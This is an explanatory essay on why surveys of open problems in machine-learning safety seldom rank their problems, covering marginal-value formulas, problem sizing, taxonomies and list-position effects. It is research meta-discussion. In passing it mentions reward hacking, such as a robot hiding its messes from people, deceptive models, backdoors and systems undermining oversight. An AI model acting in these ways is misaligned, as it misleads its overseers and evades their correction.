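# Why surveys of open problems in machine-learning safety rarely rank their problems

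## What open-problem surveys are and what ranking would add

Machine-learning safety is the branch of computer science that tries to keep systems trained on data, from image classifiers to chatbots, from causing harm. Its researchers regularly publish open-problem surveys. These documents, usually written by several authors, list and describe unsolved research problems in the field. The mathematician David Hilbert presented a famous list of unsolved problems in 1900, and safety surveys still cite him as a precedent. Most safety surveys date from 2021 or later and sort their problems into groups. Few rank them, that is, state explicitly that some problems should come before others.

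### The documents

The forerunner of these surveys, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), identified five problems behind accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems. It illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time, or cover up a mess instead of removing it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) described 29 research directions that might lower the risk of AI contributing to human extinction.

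*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) names 12 problems in four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and freak events), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (getting a system to pursue what people value) and systemic safety (protecting the computers and institutions around the system). The longest of the lists is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which is about the systems behind chatbots. It covers 18 challenges and lists more than 200 research questions, each about enough work for a dissertation.

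Two surveys from 2025 differ sharply in breadth. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers only one subfield, the study of the computations inside a neural network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers nearly all of technical safety research, in 13 sub-areas. It came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

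At least three more surveys appeared in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines the procedures organisations use to identify, assess and reduce the risks of the most capable systems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) presents 16 challenges specific to models whose trained parameters anyone can download. A second conference, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which again has 13 sub-areas, though not the same 13.

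By contrast, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did set out to rank research areas. In *Expert Survey*, they polled 53 experts on 105 sub-areas of safety research for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation.

### The forms an order can take

A list can carry more or less information about what should come first. From the weakest form to the strongest:

- Plain list. The authors separate the problems they include from everything else, and even that line is soft. Ziosi and colleagues call their list illustrative at best, and Critch and Krueger add that the issues they leave out may matter just as much.
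- Taxonomy. The authors sort the problems into categories, which shows a reader what belongs together. It does not show which category matters most. Ziosi and colleagues warn against reading importance off the number of problems in a category, since a short category may be one that researchers understand too poorly to state its problems.
- Notes on each problem. The authors attach a remark or a mark to every entry. Critch and Krueger discuss the possible harmful side effects of each direction. Ziosi and colleagues record who is best placed to act and what kind of obstacle stands in the way. Notes like these help a reader choose, but they yield an order only if they bear on how much good the work would do, and only if the reader combines them.
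- Tiers. The authors put some problems in a top class and leave each class unsorted inside.
- Full ranking. Every problem has a place relative to every other. O'Brien and colleagues come closest, with a score for each sub-area that drew enough ratings.
- Division of a budget. The authors state how much money or how many researchers each problem should get.

Moving from a taxonomy to tiers or a ranking is the large step, because it puts problems from different categories on a common scale. A reader of Hendrycks and colleagues can see that hidden "backdoors" in a model belong under monitoring and that teaching a model human values belongs under alignment, but cannot tell from the categories which to work on first. Moving from a ranking to a budget matters mainly to funders. A doctoral student choosing one problem needs only a ranking, but a foundation with $50 million must also know how far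 ahead the leading problem is and when to stop funding it.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Any ranking needs a yardstick, and the usual one here has three parts. Importance is how much harm people would avoid if they solved the problem. Neglectedness is how little work the problem receives now. Tractability is how much progress extra effort or money is likely to buy. The scheme owes much of its popularity to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In its exact form each part is a ratio, and the three ratios multiply to give marginal value, the good done by the next dollar:

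> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because a million dollars increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10 percent, but those of a $100 million field by only 1 percent.

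Two invented problems illustrate the formula. Solving problem A would avert 1,000 units of harm, and funders spend $10 million a year on it. Solving problem B would avert 2,000 units, and funders spend $100 million a year on it. Suppose each 1 percent rise in spending on either problem solves a further 0.1 percent of it. The next $1 million would then avert about 10 units of harm if spent on A, and about 2 if spent on B. The formula therefore ranks A above B, although B is twice as important.

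A's advantage shrinks as it receives more money. If returns keep the same shape at every level of spending, the combined $110 million is best split so that the next dollar does equal good on either problem, which gives A about $37 million and B about $73 million. The next dollar should therefore go to A, even though B should receive twice as much in total. More generally, under this assumption each problem's ideal share is proportional to its importance times its tractability, and neglectedness measures only how far current spending is from that ideal.

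A ranking by marginal value therefore describes the present and goes out of date as people act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that if everyone followed the same marginal advice, neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded. The next researcher can use such a ranking as it stands, but someone planning for the whole field also needs the budget calculation.

The definitions also vary between documents, which can hide one factor inside another. O'Brien and colleagues count a sub-area as tractable if an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Because the amount is fixed, a problem that already receives a lot of money should score lower, so the tractability rating partly reflects neglectedness. The IAPS team did not ask for a separate rating of neglectedness. Their "promise score" is the mean importance rating multiplied by the mean tractability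 rating, each on a scale of 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25.

### How rarely the surveys rank

The table sets the nine surveys beside the IAPS poll.

| Document | Year | Problems | Grouping | Notes on each problem | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | 5 | By where the design process went wrong | Proposed experiments | None |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | 29 | By whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems | Possible harmful side effects | None; the authors expressly decline to argue for one |
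| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | 12 | 4 areas | Scores for importance, neglectedness and tractability, in an appendix | None stated; a reader could derive one from the scores |
| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | 18 challenges, 200+ questions | 3 categories | Motivation, background, research questions | None; readers pick by interest |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 2025 | "Many"; no headline count | Methods, applications, socio-technical problems | Prose discussion | None |
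| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 2025 | 13 sub-areas | Assessment, development, control | Some topics marked as suitable for cooperation between rivals | None |
| Ziosi and colleagues | 2026 | 14 sub-sections, several problems in each | 5 stages of risk management | Type of obstacle; who should act | None |
| Casper and colleagues | 2026 | 16 | 5 groups, from training data to ecosystem monitoring | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
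| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 2026 | 13 sub-areas | Assessment, development, control, societal resilience | Recent developments; topics suitable for cooperation | Partial: a "critical" tier and lists of "most urgent" directions |
| O'Brien and colleagues (expert poll) | 2025 | 105 sub-areas | 20 categories | Mean ratings of importance and tractability | Ranking by promise score |

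None of the nine surveys gives a full ranking in its abstract or introduction. They often use the word "priority", but usually to mean that a problem belongs on the list. Sharkey and colleagues describe all their problems together as ones the field "may benefit from prioritizing". Anwar and colleagues say that they prioritized challenges that are unambiguous, ripe for research and highly relevant to the harms of current and coming models, but they use these criteria to choose their 18 challenges, not to rank them.

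*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the only survey with something like tiers. It calls three priorities critical in light of the past year: preventing and absorbing the growing number of misuse incidents, making openly downloadable models safer as they approach the best closed ones in capability, and finding evaluation and control methods that still work on systems that undermine oversight. It then names the research directions that experts judge most urgent in each of seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety.

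The tier is loose. Its seven lists contain about 35 directions, and the section numbers printed beside them lead to 12 of the report's 13 sub-areas. A funder who wanted to use the lists to drop a sub-area would find one candidate, infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, but the report also lists ways of identifying and authenticating agents among the urgent directions, under a different section number. The lists narrow the choice more within a single policy area. For example, a funder concerned only with biological weapons gets four directions to consider.

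Several people contributed to more than one of the nine surveys, so the decisions to leave the problems unranked were not independent. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for most of the period, contributed to six of them, including both Singapore documents. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on the lists of 2016 and 2021, and David Krueger on those of 2020 and 2024. Such contributors could have carried a habit of not ranking from one survey to the next. The nine are also prominent surveys rather than a random sample, so a lesser-known list with a proper ranking may well exist.

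In the IAPS study, O'Brien and colleagues also looked for rankings and found none. They name four high-quality overviews of the field: the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a survey by Reuel and colleagues, the list by Anwar and colleagues and the first Singapore document. They write that "none of these attempt to explicitly rank research directions". They had a motive to find this gap because it justified their own study, but the claim is true of the two overviews that appear in the table above. They add that earlier expert polls asked about governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety, and produced no comparative list of technical topics either.

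Their four overviews leave out the main exception, the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues. In an appendix on prioritization, Hendrycks and colleagues observe that new researchers may be able to do more good on some problems than on others. They define three levels each of importance, neglectedness and tractability, and rate all 12 problems on all three. They neither multiply the ratings nor sort the problems by them, and they describe the result as a rough sketch of the situation at the time. They open the main text by complaining that it is often unclear which problems to prioritize, but conclude that safety requires research in all four areas.

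## How large a listed problem is

The counts in these documents, from 5 problems to more than 200 questions, are a poor guide to how much of the field each one covers, because the listed problems vary greatly in size. For example, Critch and Krueger make interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, one of their 29 research directions, under the name "transparency and explainability". Anwar and colleagues make it one of their 18 challenges and divide it into eleven parts. Sharkey and colleagues devote a whole survey to a single branch of it, mechanistic interpretability. Nanda, one of Sharkey's co-authors, had already divided that branch into more than 200 projects for newcomers looking for somewhere to start, in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022).

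| Document | Entries | Example of an entry | What sets the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 5 problems | Avoiding negative side effects | A way in which a design can go wrong |
| Critch and Krueger | 29 directions | Preference learning | An existing area of AI research |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 4 areas, 12 problems | Robustness; adversarial robustness | No stated rule |
| Anwar and colleagues | 18 challenges, 200+ questions | Jailbreaks and prompt injections (a challenge) | For questions, about one dissertation |
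| O'Brien and colleagues | 20 categories, 105 sub-areas | Cyber-capability evaluations (a sub-area) | What a questionnaire can hold |
| Nanda | 200+ projects | Interpreting a small model that permutes lists | A few days to about three months, for most |

### How the authors set the size

Only Anwar et al. and Nanda say how much work an entry should take. Amodei et al. looked for problems that were ready for experiments, and the five they chose are broad. Under negative side effects alone they describe five approaches, from penalising a system for changing its surroundings to making it uncertain about its own objective. Critch and Krueger deliberately sampled from conceptually diverse areas of AI research, and they expect researchers to pursue many of these areas for reasons unrelated to safety. A single direction on their list is therefore about as large as a subfield.

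Hendrycks and colleagues work at two sizes in one paper. Their abstract presents "four problems ready for research", and their appendix scores twelve.

O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS took most of the first draft of their list of sub-areas from Anwar and colleagues, then asked about 15 experts what to add, remove or reword. They say they were trying to cover the field fully while keeping the survey short enough for people to finish, and that these judgments may have biased the selection. A sub-area in their survey is usually much larger than a dissertation question, since they asked respondents what another $10 million would achieve in it.

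The same topic can appear at different levels in different documents. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists it as one of five problems. Anwar and colleagues cover it in one of seven subsections of their challenge on evaluation. In the IAPS poll, it is part of the name of a category that has several sub-areas.

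### The dissertation rule

In their reader's guide, Anwar and colleagues describe each question as roughly the size of a problem that could form the basis of a research dissertation. In the introduction they say "graduate thesis" and add that many of the questions offer several angles of attack and could easily support more exhaustive study. For many of the questions, a thesis is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of their size.

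Questions of this size suit doctoral students. Each question on the list takes about one dissertation to answer, so a student can compare them on their merits without first working out which are feasible. The challenges are also self-contained, and the technical ones require only what a first-year graduate student would know.

A funder can estimate a budget for the list in Anwar and colleagues by assuming one doctoral student per question. If a doctorate costs $300,000 in stipend, fees and computing, a round figure chosen for illustration, 200 questions would cost $60 million. An average challenge, with about 11 questions, would cost a little over $3 million. The $10 million in the IAPS tractability question would pay for about 33 students. A funder can at least see from this that an IAPS sub-area and a question in Anwar and colleagues are not comparable in size.

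The rule also favours work that one person can do. In the IAPS poll, respondents rated eight sub-areas as highly important but out of reach with $10 million over two years. Some are security engineering problems, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, which O'Brien and colleagues think need larger programmes lasting several years. A list made only of dissertation-sized problems would have to omit such work or cut it into pieces that achieve little separately.

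Problems of equal size are easier to rank. If every entry costs about the same, ranking them by expected benefit gives the same order as ranking them by benefit per dollar. In this respect, the list by Anwar and colleagues is better suited to ranking than any other survey in the table, but its length makes it hard to rank.

### Nanda's graded projects

Nanda sorted his projects into nine categories and gave each a difficulty grade, with a rough guess at the time it would take:

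- A: a good beginner's problem, a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- B: open to beginners but substantial, at least several weeks.
- C: harder or vaguer, possibly two to three months for an intern.
- D: ambitious, and only a rough idea that still needs planning.

He also starred the projects that excited him, based on what he called his personal tastes. The stars are the closest thing in the list to a judgment of importance, but they reflect one researcher's enthusiasm, and he did not use them to rank the projects. He chose projects on which a newcomer could easily make progress, and warned that many impactful directions were less concrete and not on the list.

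Readers supplied an order. One reader, Jay Bailey, copied the projects into *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* and explained how to sort it by difficulty, which he expected to be its most common use. Another reader, Kunvar, then made a version with filters. The title undercounts the projects, since Kunvar's version reaches row 214 in the sixth of the nine categories.

Sorting by grade does not separate the projects much, because just over half of them tie at B. Of those 214 rows, 39 have an A, 108 a B, 60 a C and 7 a D. (The table gives each project one letter, where Bailey's spreadsheet sometimes has a range such as B-C.) The grades also measure difficulty rather than value. They help a beginner find a feasible project, but a funder gains little from knowing that a project would take two weeks.

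Even a list of projects contains entries of very unequal size. "Permuting lists" is rated A. "Explore Deep Double Descent", rated D, concerns a phenomenon with its own research literature, in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as the model grows. Elsewhere the tables split one question into several rows. Four consecutive rows cover how models with three or four layers differ from models with two, each with a different thing to look for. Eight rows depend on an earlier one, which is about finding a good way to identify the texts that most strongly activate a given component of a model. A reader cannot sensibly judge those eight without a view on the earlier row.

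Small entries also go out of date quickly. In July 2024 Nanda added a note that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems worth working on. The list did not cover sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into separate, more readable features, which he by then considered one of the more interesting areas. A heading like "transparency and explainability" would still work today because it is too broad for one new technique to displace.

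### What size does to a ranking

A survey that lists large problems has few entries to compare, but each one is hard to rate because it mixes good projects with poor ones. Suppose experts would rate the three parts of one area 5, 3 and 1 for promise, a mean of 3. An area rated 4 would rank above it, even though the best part to fund, rated 5, is in the lower-ranked area. A funder who reads only the ranking of areas will miss that part.

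Whether the mean is misleading depends on how the money will be spent. If a funder spreads grants evenly over an area, the funder will get about the mean of 3, and the rival is the better choice. If the funder can pick out the strong part, the 5 is the relevant score. Two experts who agree about every project in an area may still score the area differently, because one judges it by its best project and the other by its typical project.

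A list that divides the field finely soon has too many entries for anyone to compare. Twelve problems make 66 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. Rating each entry separately takes far less work than comparing pairs, but raters still need to know enough about each entry they rate. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only areas in which they had expertise, because the list was so broad. Their 53 respondents produced 546 assessments, about ten each and about five for each of the 105 sub-areas. Spread over 200 questions, the same number of assessments would average fewer than three per question, and the team discarded any sub-area with two ratings or fewer. Nanda graded more than 200 entries on his own, but they all came from one subfield he knew, and he called the grades very rough guesses.

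One compromise is to rank the areas first and then the projects inside the best areas. This requires fewer comparisons, but it can miss the best project, since an area whose projects score 5, 3 and 1 may be eliminated at the first stage. Asking raters for the best project in each area as well as an overall score would reduce that risk.

The way authors divide the field also affects how many places a topic takes in a ranking. Suppose a survey ranks ten areas by promise, with evaluation first. Its authors then split evaluation into six parts, and experts rate each part as highly as they rated the whole. The six parts take the first six places, the areas that were second to fifth move to seventh to tenth, and the other five drop out of the top ten. If a funder divides a budget equally among the top ten, evaluation's share rises from 10 to 60 percent, although no expert has changed their mind.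 This is a reason to be cautious about topics that fill several places, as evaluation does with six of the top ten in the IAPS poll, though each of those six also needed high ratings of its own.

In the exact formula for marginal value, the size of a listed problem makes no difference by itself. Problem A, discussed earlier, would avert 1,000 units of harm if solved and receives $10 million a year, so the next $1 million averts 10 units. If A were split into two equal halves, each would be worth 500 units and receive $5 million. The same $1 million would then raise spending on one half by 20 percent and solve 2 percent of it, again averting 10 units, because each half is half as important but twice as neglected.

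The effects of a problem's size on importance and tractability need not cancel when both are rated on a five-point scale. In the IAPS poll, importance meant agreement that solving a sub-area would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It is easier to agree with this for a wider sub-area. Respondents judged tractability against a fixed $10 million, which goes further in a narrow sub-area. Suppose a wide sub-area scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, giving a promise score (importance times tractability) of 15. If its two halves each score 4 on both, each gets 16 and ranks above the original. If each half scores 3 for importance and 4 for tractability, each gets 12 and ranks below it. The result depends on how strongly raters react to size, which nobody compiling a ranking can know in advance.

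The same pull may explain part of a pattern in Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a ranked agenda from a company that works on AI security. The priorities ranked most important tend to need action by governments or large institutions, while the most cost-effective ones are smaller building blocks, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident-response practices.

### Neglectedness depends on where the line falls

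Adversarial robustness means making a system withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues score 12 problems for neglectedness on a three-level scale, and only adversarial robustness gets the lowest score, because it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They add that robustness to attacks of a kind the designers did not anticipate is fairly neglected. Most researchers had studied attackers who may change an input only slightly, for instance by altering an image's pixels too little for a person to notice. Real attackers have no reason to accept that limit, and someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

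As an invented example, suppose funders spend $100 million a year on adversarial robustness, including $5 million on unforeseen attacks. Another $1 million would increase spending on the broad problem by 1 percent, or on the narrow one by 20 percent. The narrow problem looks twenty times as neglected, but solving it would prevent less harm. Assume the two problems are equally tractable. If unforeseen attacks account for 5 percent of the harm, the extra money does equal good either way. If unforeseen attacks account for half of the harm, money for the narrow problem does ten times as much good. Money for the narrower problem therefore does more good only if that problem's share of the harm exceeds its share of the spending.

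Almost any project will look neglected if its author describes it narrowly enough. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this in their definitions. A problem that receives little work gets only the middle score for neglectedness if adjacent problems are hardly neglected. Under that rule, robustness to unforeseen adversaries would score only one level higher if it were listed separately.

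## How problems are grouped, and the order a list has anyway

How authors group problems affects what kind of problem a reader takes each one to be. Deceptive behaviour, for example, means that a model gives the people who run it a false picture of what it knows, does or aims at, and hardly any two groups of authors would put it in the same category.

The table compares five of the surveys on this point. It also includes *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which sorts about 300 papers by the strategies of conventional safety engineering.

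| Document | What decides the group | Groups | Where deception falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Where in the design process things went wrong | Wrong objective; objective too costly to check often; poor learning from a correct objective | Reward hacking, under wrong objective |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Kind of protection | Withstanding hazards; identifying them; steering systems; reducing hazards in deployment | Identifying hazards |
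| Anwar and colleagues | Kind of knowledge | Scientific understanding; development and deployment methods; sociotechnical challenges | Four challenges in two categories |
| Critch and Krueger | Number of people and AI systems | One or many people delegating to one or many systems; within each, comprehension, instruction and control | One person, one system, comprehension |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Part of the research process | Methods (decompose, describe, validate); applications; socio-technical problems | Applications |
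| Mohseni and colleagues | Engineering strategy | Inherently safe design; better performance and robustness; error detection while running | No clear place |

### One problem in six schemes

In the scheme of Amodei and colleagues, the closest problem to deception is reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective but defeats its purpose. Their cleaning robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, might hide whenever people are around so that nobody can tell it about new ones. The scheme classes reward hacking as a fault that begins with the objective, so a reader will probably look for a better objective. It does not indicate that the designer may be unable to see the fault.

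Hendrycks and colleagues file honesty under monitoring, because people cannot supervise a model whose statements misrepresent what it has learned. They suggest tests that detect when a model contradicts itself. They also put backdoors there, which make a model misbehave only in circumstances that an attacker has chosen. A reader of the monitoring section would set out to build detectors. The problem of giving a model the right aims in the first place is in a different section, on alignment.

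Anwar and colleagues divide deception among four challenges. The challenge on agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) has a part on how pursuing a goal can encourage undesirable behaviour. The challenge on finetuning, the further training that shapes a model's conduct, has a part on training that may produce only superficial alignment. A model's written reasoning, which may mislead, comes under interpretability, and the detection of backdoors comes under poisoning. This arrangement shows that several kinds of expertise bear on deception. But a newcomer who reads a single challenge will meet only part of the topic, and a funder who wants to know how much work on deception the survey proposes must add it up across all four.

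Readers of Critch and Krueger's report have to work out for themselves where a system that misleads its users belongs. One system misleading one user falls under failures of comprehension between a single person and a single system, where the report also puts transparency and calibrated reports of confidence. If two systems mislead the user together, the problem moves to another part of the report. Theirs is the only one of the six schemes in which the number of parties matters so much, and that number has little to do with why a system would mislead anyone.

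Sharkey and colleagues treat the detection of unsafe thinking inside a model as an application of interpretability, but the obstacle to it may be in their section on methods. One way to look for deception is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal activity. They caution that probes detect correlations, not causes, so a probe for deception might respond to something that merely tends to accompany it. A student who cares about deception and goes straight to the applications could miss this obstacle.

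Mohseni and colleagues define dependability as a low rate of wrong predictions on a test set. This definition doesn't account for a model that performs well on the test but misleads people elsewhere. They come closest to addressing this when they remark that what a model has learned may differ from what its designers intended.

### Why the groups give no order

All of these schemes group problems by similarity, and similarity alone does not determine priority. Grouping honesty with backdoors is the same as grouping backdoors with honesty, so it does not show which should come first. The 12 problems of Hendrycks and colleagues can be ordered in about 479 million ways, all of them compatible with the four areas.

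Mohseni and colleagues explicitly offer their taxonomy as a checklist that designers can use to see whether a system has a wide enough variety of safety strategies. Every item on such a checklist deserves a look, so the order hardly matters.

Two of the schemes do contain a sequence. Critch and Krueger describe how progress in settings with one person and one system helps with settings that have many of each, and how progress on comprehension helps with instruction, which in turn helps with control. This order has some bearing on a problem's value, because a result that helps with later problems is worth more than one that helps with nothing else. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for reverse engineering a neural network, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. If the tests fail, they go back and improve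 the parts or the hypotheses.

Decomposition comes first because the other two steps depend on it, but the next researcher may do more good at a later step, so the order isn't a ranking. Suppose the three steps succeed 80, 80 and 20 percent of the time, and a usable result needs all of them. The whole procedure then works 12.8 percent of the time. Raising the success rate of decomposition to 90 percent would increase this to 14.4 percent, while raising that of testing to 30 percent would increase it to 19.2 percent. If a ten-point improvement costs the same at either step, money spent on testing raises the overall success rate four times as much.

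### What the authors leave out

The strongest judgment of priority in an unranked survey is the choice of which problems to include. Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring the safety of language models would be very difficult without overcoming it. They also favoured challenges that are unambiguous (by which they mean not speculative), ripe for research and highly relevant to harm.

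These criteria resemble those a ranking would use. Relevance to harm is a rough form of importance, and readiness for research is a rough form of tractability, but neglectedness is not included. The main difference from a ranking is that readers see only which challenges met the criteria, not by how much.

The requirement that a challenge not be speculative is the most debatable of the three. Suppose problem X will certainly cause 100 units of harm, while problem Y has a 5 percent chance of being real and would cause 10,000 units if it is. Y's expected harm is 500 units, five times X's, yet a filter against speculation keeps X and drops Y. A reasonable defence of the filter is that researchers find it hard to make progress on a problem they cannot state clearly. But that is an argument about tractability, which a ranking would have to weigh against the fivefold difference in harm.

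Amodei and colleagues filtered in a similar way. They looked for problems ready for experiments and set aside scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they said can make discussion needlessly speculative. They also left out privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, though they said they strongly support work on them. Hendrycks and colleagues leaned towards the long term, emphasising rare, extreme events and problems likely to get harder as systems become more capable. They still looked for directions that researchers could start or continue within a few years, so all three surveys selected problems partly for readiness. Each survey therefore puts important but poorly defined problems at a disadvantage, and reading several of them does not correct for this.

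Critch and Krueger aimed for variety, and they kept directions with possible harmful side effects because otherwise the result would have been "a very empty document". They also give separate sections to the debates and the risks they omit. They say that an omission implies nothing about importance, but it still puts a topic at a disadvantage, because a student who uses the list to find a problem will not find that topic there.

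### Length and place

Authors also give some topics more pages than others, and readers may take the extra space as a sign of importance. Amodei and colleagues say that they review earlier work at length for safe exploration and distributional shift (when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on) because a good deal of it exists. They say their treatment of reward hacking and side effects is more exploratory because less exists. Space given for this reason partly reflects how much work others have already done, which is closer to the opposite of neglectedness than to importance.

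The length of a group can also conflict with the writers' views. Critch and Krueger spend 25 pages on settings with one person and one system and 8 pages on settings with many of each. Each direction gets about two pages in either case, but twelve of the report's 29 directions (41 percent) are in the one-to-one setting and four (14 percent) are in the many-to-many setting. Yet Critch and Krueger question in one subsection whether the one-to-one setting is adequate.

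In the survey by Anwar and colleagues, governance takes up about 13 pages and the risks of agents 4, but nothing in their criteria implies that governance matters three times as much.

A list must also start somewhere, and the starting point usually follows from the grouping. Authors who group by stage start at the earliest stage, and those who group by number start with one. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with robustness, so the second problem in their list is adversarial robustness, which they score as the least neglected of the 12. Anwar and colleagues tell readers that they can take the challenges in any order, but their list begins with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

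### What position does to attention

Economists and physicists have measured how much an item's place in a list matters. The cleanest evidence comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation that emails a list of new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. Staff numbered each paper once it had cleared administrative checks, and the email listed the papers in that order. Neither the authors nor the staff tried to influence the order, and papers by highly cited authors were no more likely to appear near the top.

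Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First*, compared papers within the same week, which had about 20 papers on average. The first paper received 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations. The last paper also received extra views and downloads. The advantage of coming first was larger in longer lists and smaller in summer, when subscribers may be less busy. Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation is that readers short of time look at the first few papers and little else. About half of the subscribers received only papers on topics they had selected, so a paper's position in their lists could differ from the position measured, and the true effect is probably somewhat larger than these figures.

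On arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication, authors can influence the order, which complicates the comparison. During the period studied, the daily announcement listed papers roughly in order of submission, so an author who submitted just after the 16:00 deadline had a good chance of appearing at the top the next day. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) examined 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 and found that those in first place had a median citation count 83 percent higher than papers lower down. Much of the gap came from authors who pushed their best work to the top. Among papers that reached first place despite being submitted more than 30 minutes after the deadline, the advantage was 44 percent. That figure rests on only 147 papers, but Haque and Ginsparg found the same pattern in two areas of particle physics, where the accidental advantages were 38 and 71 percent.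 In astrophysics, a paper's position made almost no difference beyond seventh place.

The end of a list attracts attention too. A follow-up paper, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010), found that papers in the more experimental of the two particle-physics areas had a median of 12 citations if they landed by chance in first or last place, and 6 if in the middle. Geography doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since the gap between first place and the middle was 13 to 6 among European and North American papers alone. Papers from Asia tended to land mid-list, because the deadline falls in the middle of the night in much of Asia, and they also received fewer citations overall.

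A note saying that a list's order means nothing would probably remove only part of the order's effect on readers. Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018), in *Being in the Right Place*, tested whether readers favour the top because they assume that somebody put the best items there. They used another email service for economists, whose editors normally try to put the most interesting papers first. When the researchers randomised the order, the advantage of the top place shrank but did not disappear. Readers also downloaded the bottom paper more often than the one just above it, which they would not do if they were reading the order as a descending scale of quality. About 72 percent of users favoured both ends.

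Journals are closer to surveys than emails are, because readers can go back to an issue for years. Between 1975 and 1997, the *European Economic Review* ordered some issues by the first author's surname and others at the editors' discretion (VoxEU, *Are leading academic papers really better quality*). Coupé, Ginsburgh and Noury (2010) used this difference in *Are leading papers of better quality?* to estimate that about two thirds of a leading article's extra citations came from its place and one third from its quality. In *The Visibility Premium*, Kok, Lippi and Becker (2026) studied 1,456 articles in the *Economic Journal*, using a period when the journal ordered them alphabetically. They found that articles in places seven to nine received 20 percent fewer citations over two years than those in places one to three, and 28 percent fewer over five.

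### How far this carries over to a survey

All of these studies concern lists of finished papers, and the effect could be weaker for a list of research problems. Opening a paper takes a few seconds, but a dissertation takes years, and a student will normally discuss the choice of problem with a supervisor. The arXiv announcements also printed whole abstracts, so only the first two papers fitted on a screen, whereas a reader of Anwar and colleagues can use the contents page to look over the titles of all 18 challenges in a few minutes.

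Other differences suggest that order may matter more in a survey than in the emails. The main text of that survey runs to about 100 pages, and its reader's guide acknowledges that many people will not finish it. Both email studies found that coming first was a larger advantage in longer lists. A student also can't choose a problem without having read about it, however carefully they decide. In the NBER data, the effect on citations was nearly as large as the effect on views, so the extra attention did carry over to a more considered decision, though citing a paper is a much smaller commitment than spending years on a problem.

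The first item in a list may also not be the first one a reader sees. Haque and Ginsparg report that about 85 percent of computer scientists who read the arXiv listings on the web used a page that showed each day's papers in reverse order. A reader who reaches a survey through a search engine or a link to one section may start anywhere.

The effect of position is modest even on generous assumptions. If readers gave 18 challenges equal attention, each would get 5.6 percent of it. If the first then received 30 percent more than each of the others, as in the NBER emails, its share would be 7.1 percent. An omitted challenge would get no attention. Selection therefore influences what readers work on much more than position does, and authors who want to avoid an accidental ranking should consider their inclusion criteria before the order of their sections.

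Position is the easier of the two to fix. Since September 2015 the NBER has randomised the order of papers in each announcement. A survey published as a web page could do the same for its top-level groups. The order within some groups would have to stay fixed, since the three steps of reverse engineering make little sense shuffled.

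## Notes on importance, neglectedness and tractability

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the most systematic notes in any of the surveys, marking each problem with one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Critch, who co-wrote the 2020 list, also gave research areas numerical scores in a separate post of his own. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that importance alone is not enough, because researchers on a very popular problem get in each other's way and may lose the race to publish, and some problems that would be decisive for safety are infeasible.

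They define the levels as follows. A permanent catastrophe is one from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction.

| Dots | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress reduces risks of catastrophes | One of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | Large efforts are unlikely to be very fruitful now, because of conceptual bottlenecks or because the work needs far more advanced systems |
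| 2 | Progress directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes | Some attention at leading conferences, or neighbouring problems are hardly neglected | Researchers can expect reliable, continual progress |
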